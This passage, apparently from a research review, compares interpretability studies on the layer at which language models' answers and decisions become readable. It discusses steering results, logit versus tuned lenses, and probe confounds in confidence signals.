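Assefa and Cho could read which document the model had chosen most clearly at layer 13, while the model was producing the answer. Steering one way along the direction they found there raised the share of answers taken from the second document from 52% to 75%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32%. Random directions left it at 51–52%. A separate signal, for whether the model would mention the conflict between the documents, was clearest at layer 17, before the response began.

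The early and late results come from studies that differ in almost every respect:

| | Assefa and Cho, earliest readout | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One answer's log probability minus the other's | Probability of the correct answer |
| Task | Choose between two answers in the prompt | Maths, logic, planning and science questions |
| Position | Where the answer begins | End of each reasoning step |
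| Models | One, with 0.8 billion parameters | Nine, with 7 to 32 billion |
| Onset | Layer 4.5 of 24 | Gradual rise, often steep near the end |

The choice of what to measure probably explains much of the gap. If "Paris" has a probability of 2% and "Rome" 0.27%, the difference in log probability is already 2, which is a clear preference for "Paris". But a test that requires a probability of 30% would not detect this preference until later layers had ruled out most of the vocabulary.

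The type of lens can also affect how early a signal appears. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens showed one circuit only from layer 9, while the tuned lens showed it six layers earlier. Lens type is a less likely explanation for the late onset that Li and colleagues found, because the two lenses agreed on at least 99% of yes-or-no classifications in four checks.

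Li and colleagues also tested the late signal by removing the answer's unembedding direction from the residual stream. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, with the largest effect in late layers. But they tested only four depths, all in the upper half of the model, and reported the strongest of four intervention strengths. The test could not have found an earlier site, or one where the model represents the answer in another direction.

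Where a decision forms also depends on the task, though the raw figures overstate the difference. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how much a model's answers would vary in meaning. The probes first succeeded at a median depth of 5% for factual questions and 30% for multi-step reasoning. But for 9 of the 11 combinations of model and factual task, the probe at that depth did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The early success on factual questions may therefore reflect the questions' wording rather than anything the model had worked out.

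There is less evidence for differences between models. With the same kind of readout, Assefa and Cho got their clearest results at similar relative depths in Qwen (layer 13 of 24) and Gemma 3 1B (layer 12 of 26). Li and colleagues found a stronger late rise in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its ordinary counterpart, but a much smaller difference at 7 billion parameters. Nobody has run the early and late readouts on the same large models and tasks, so we can't say how much of the remaining gap comes from model size.
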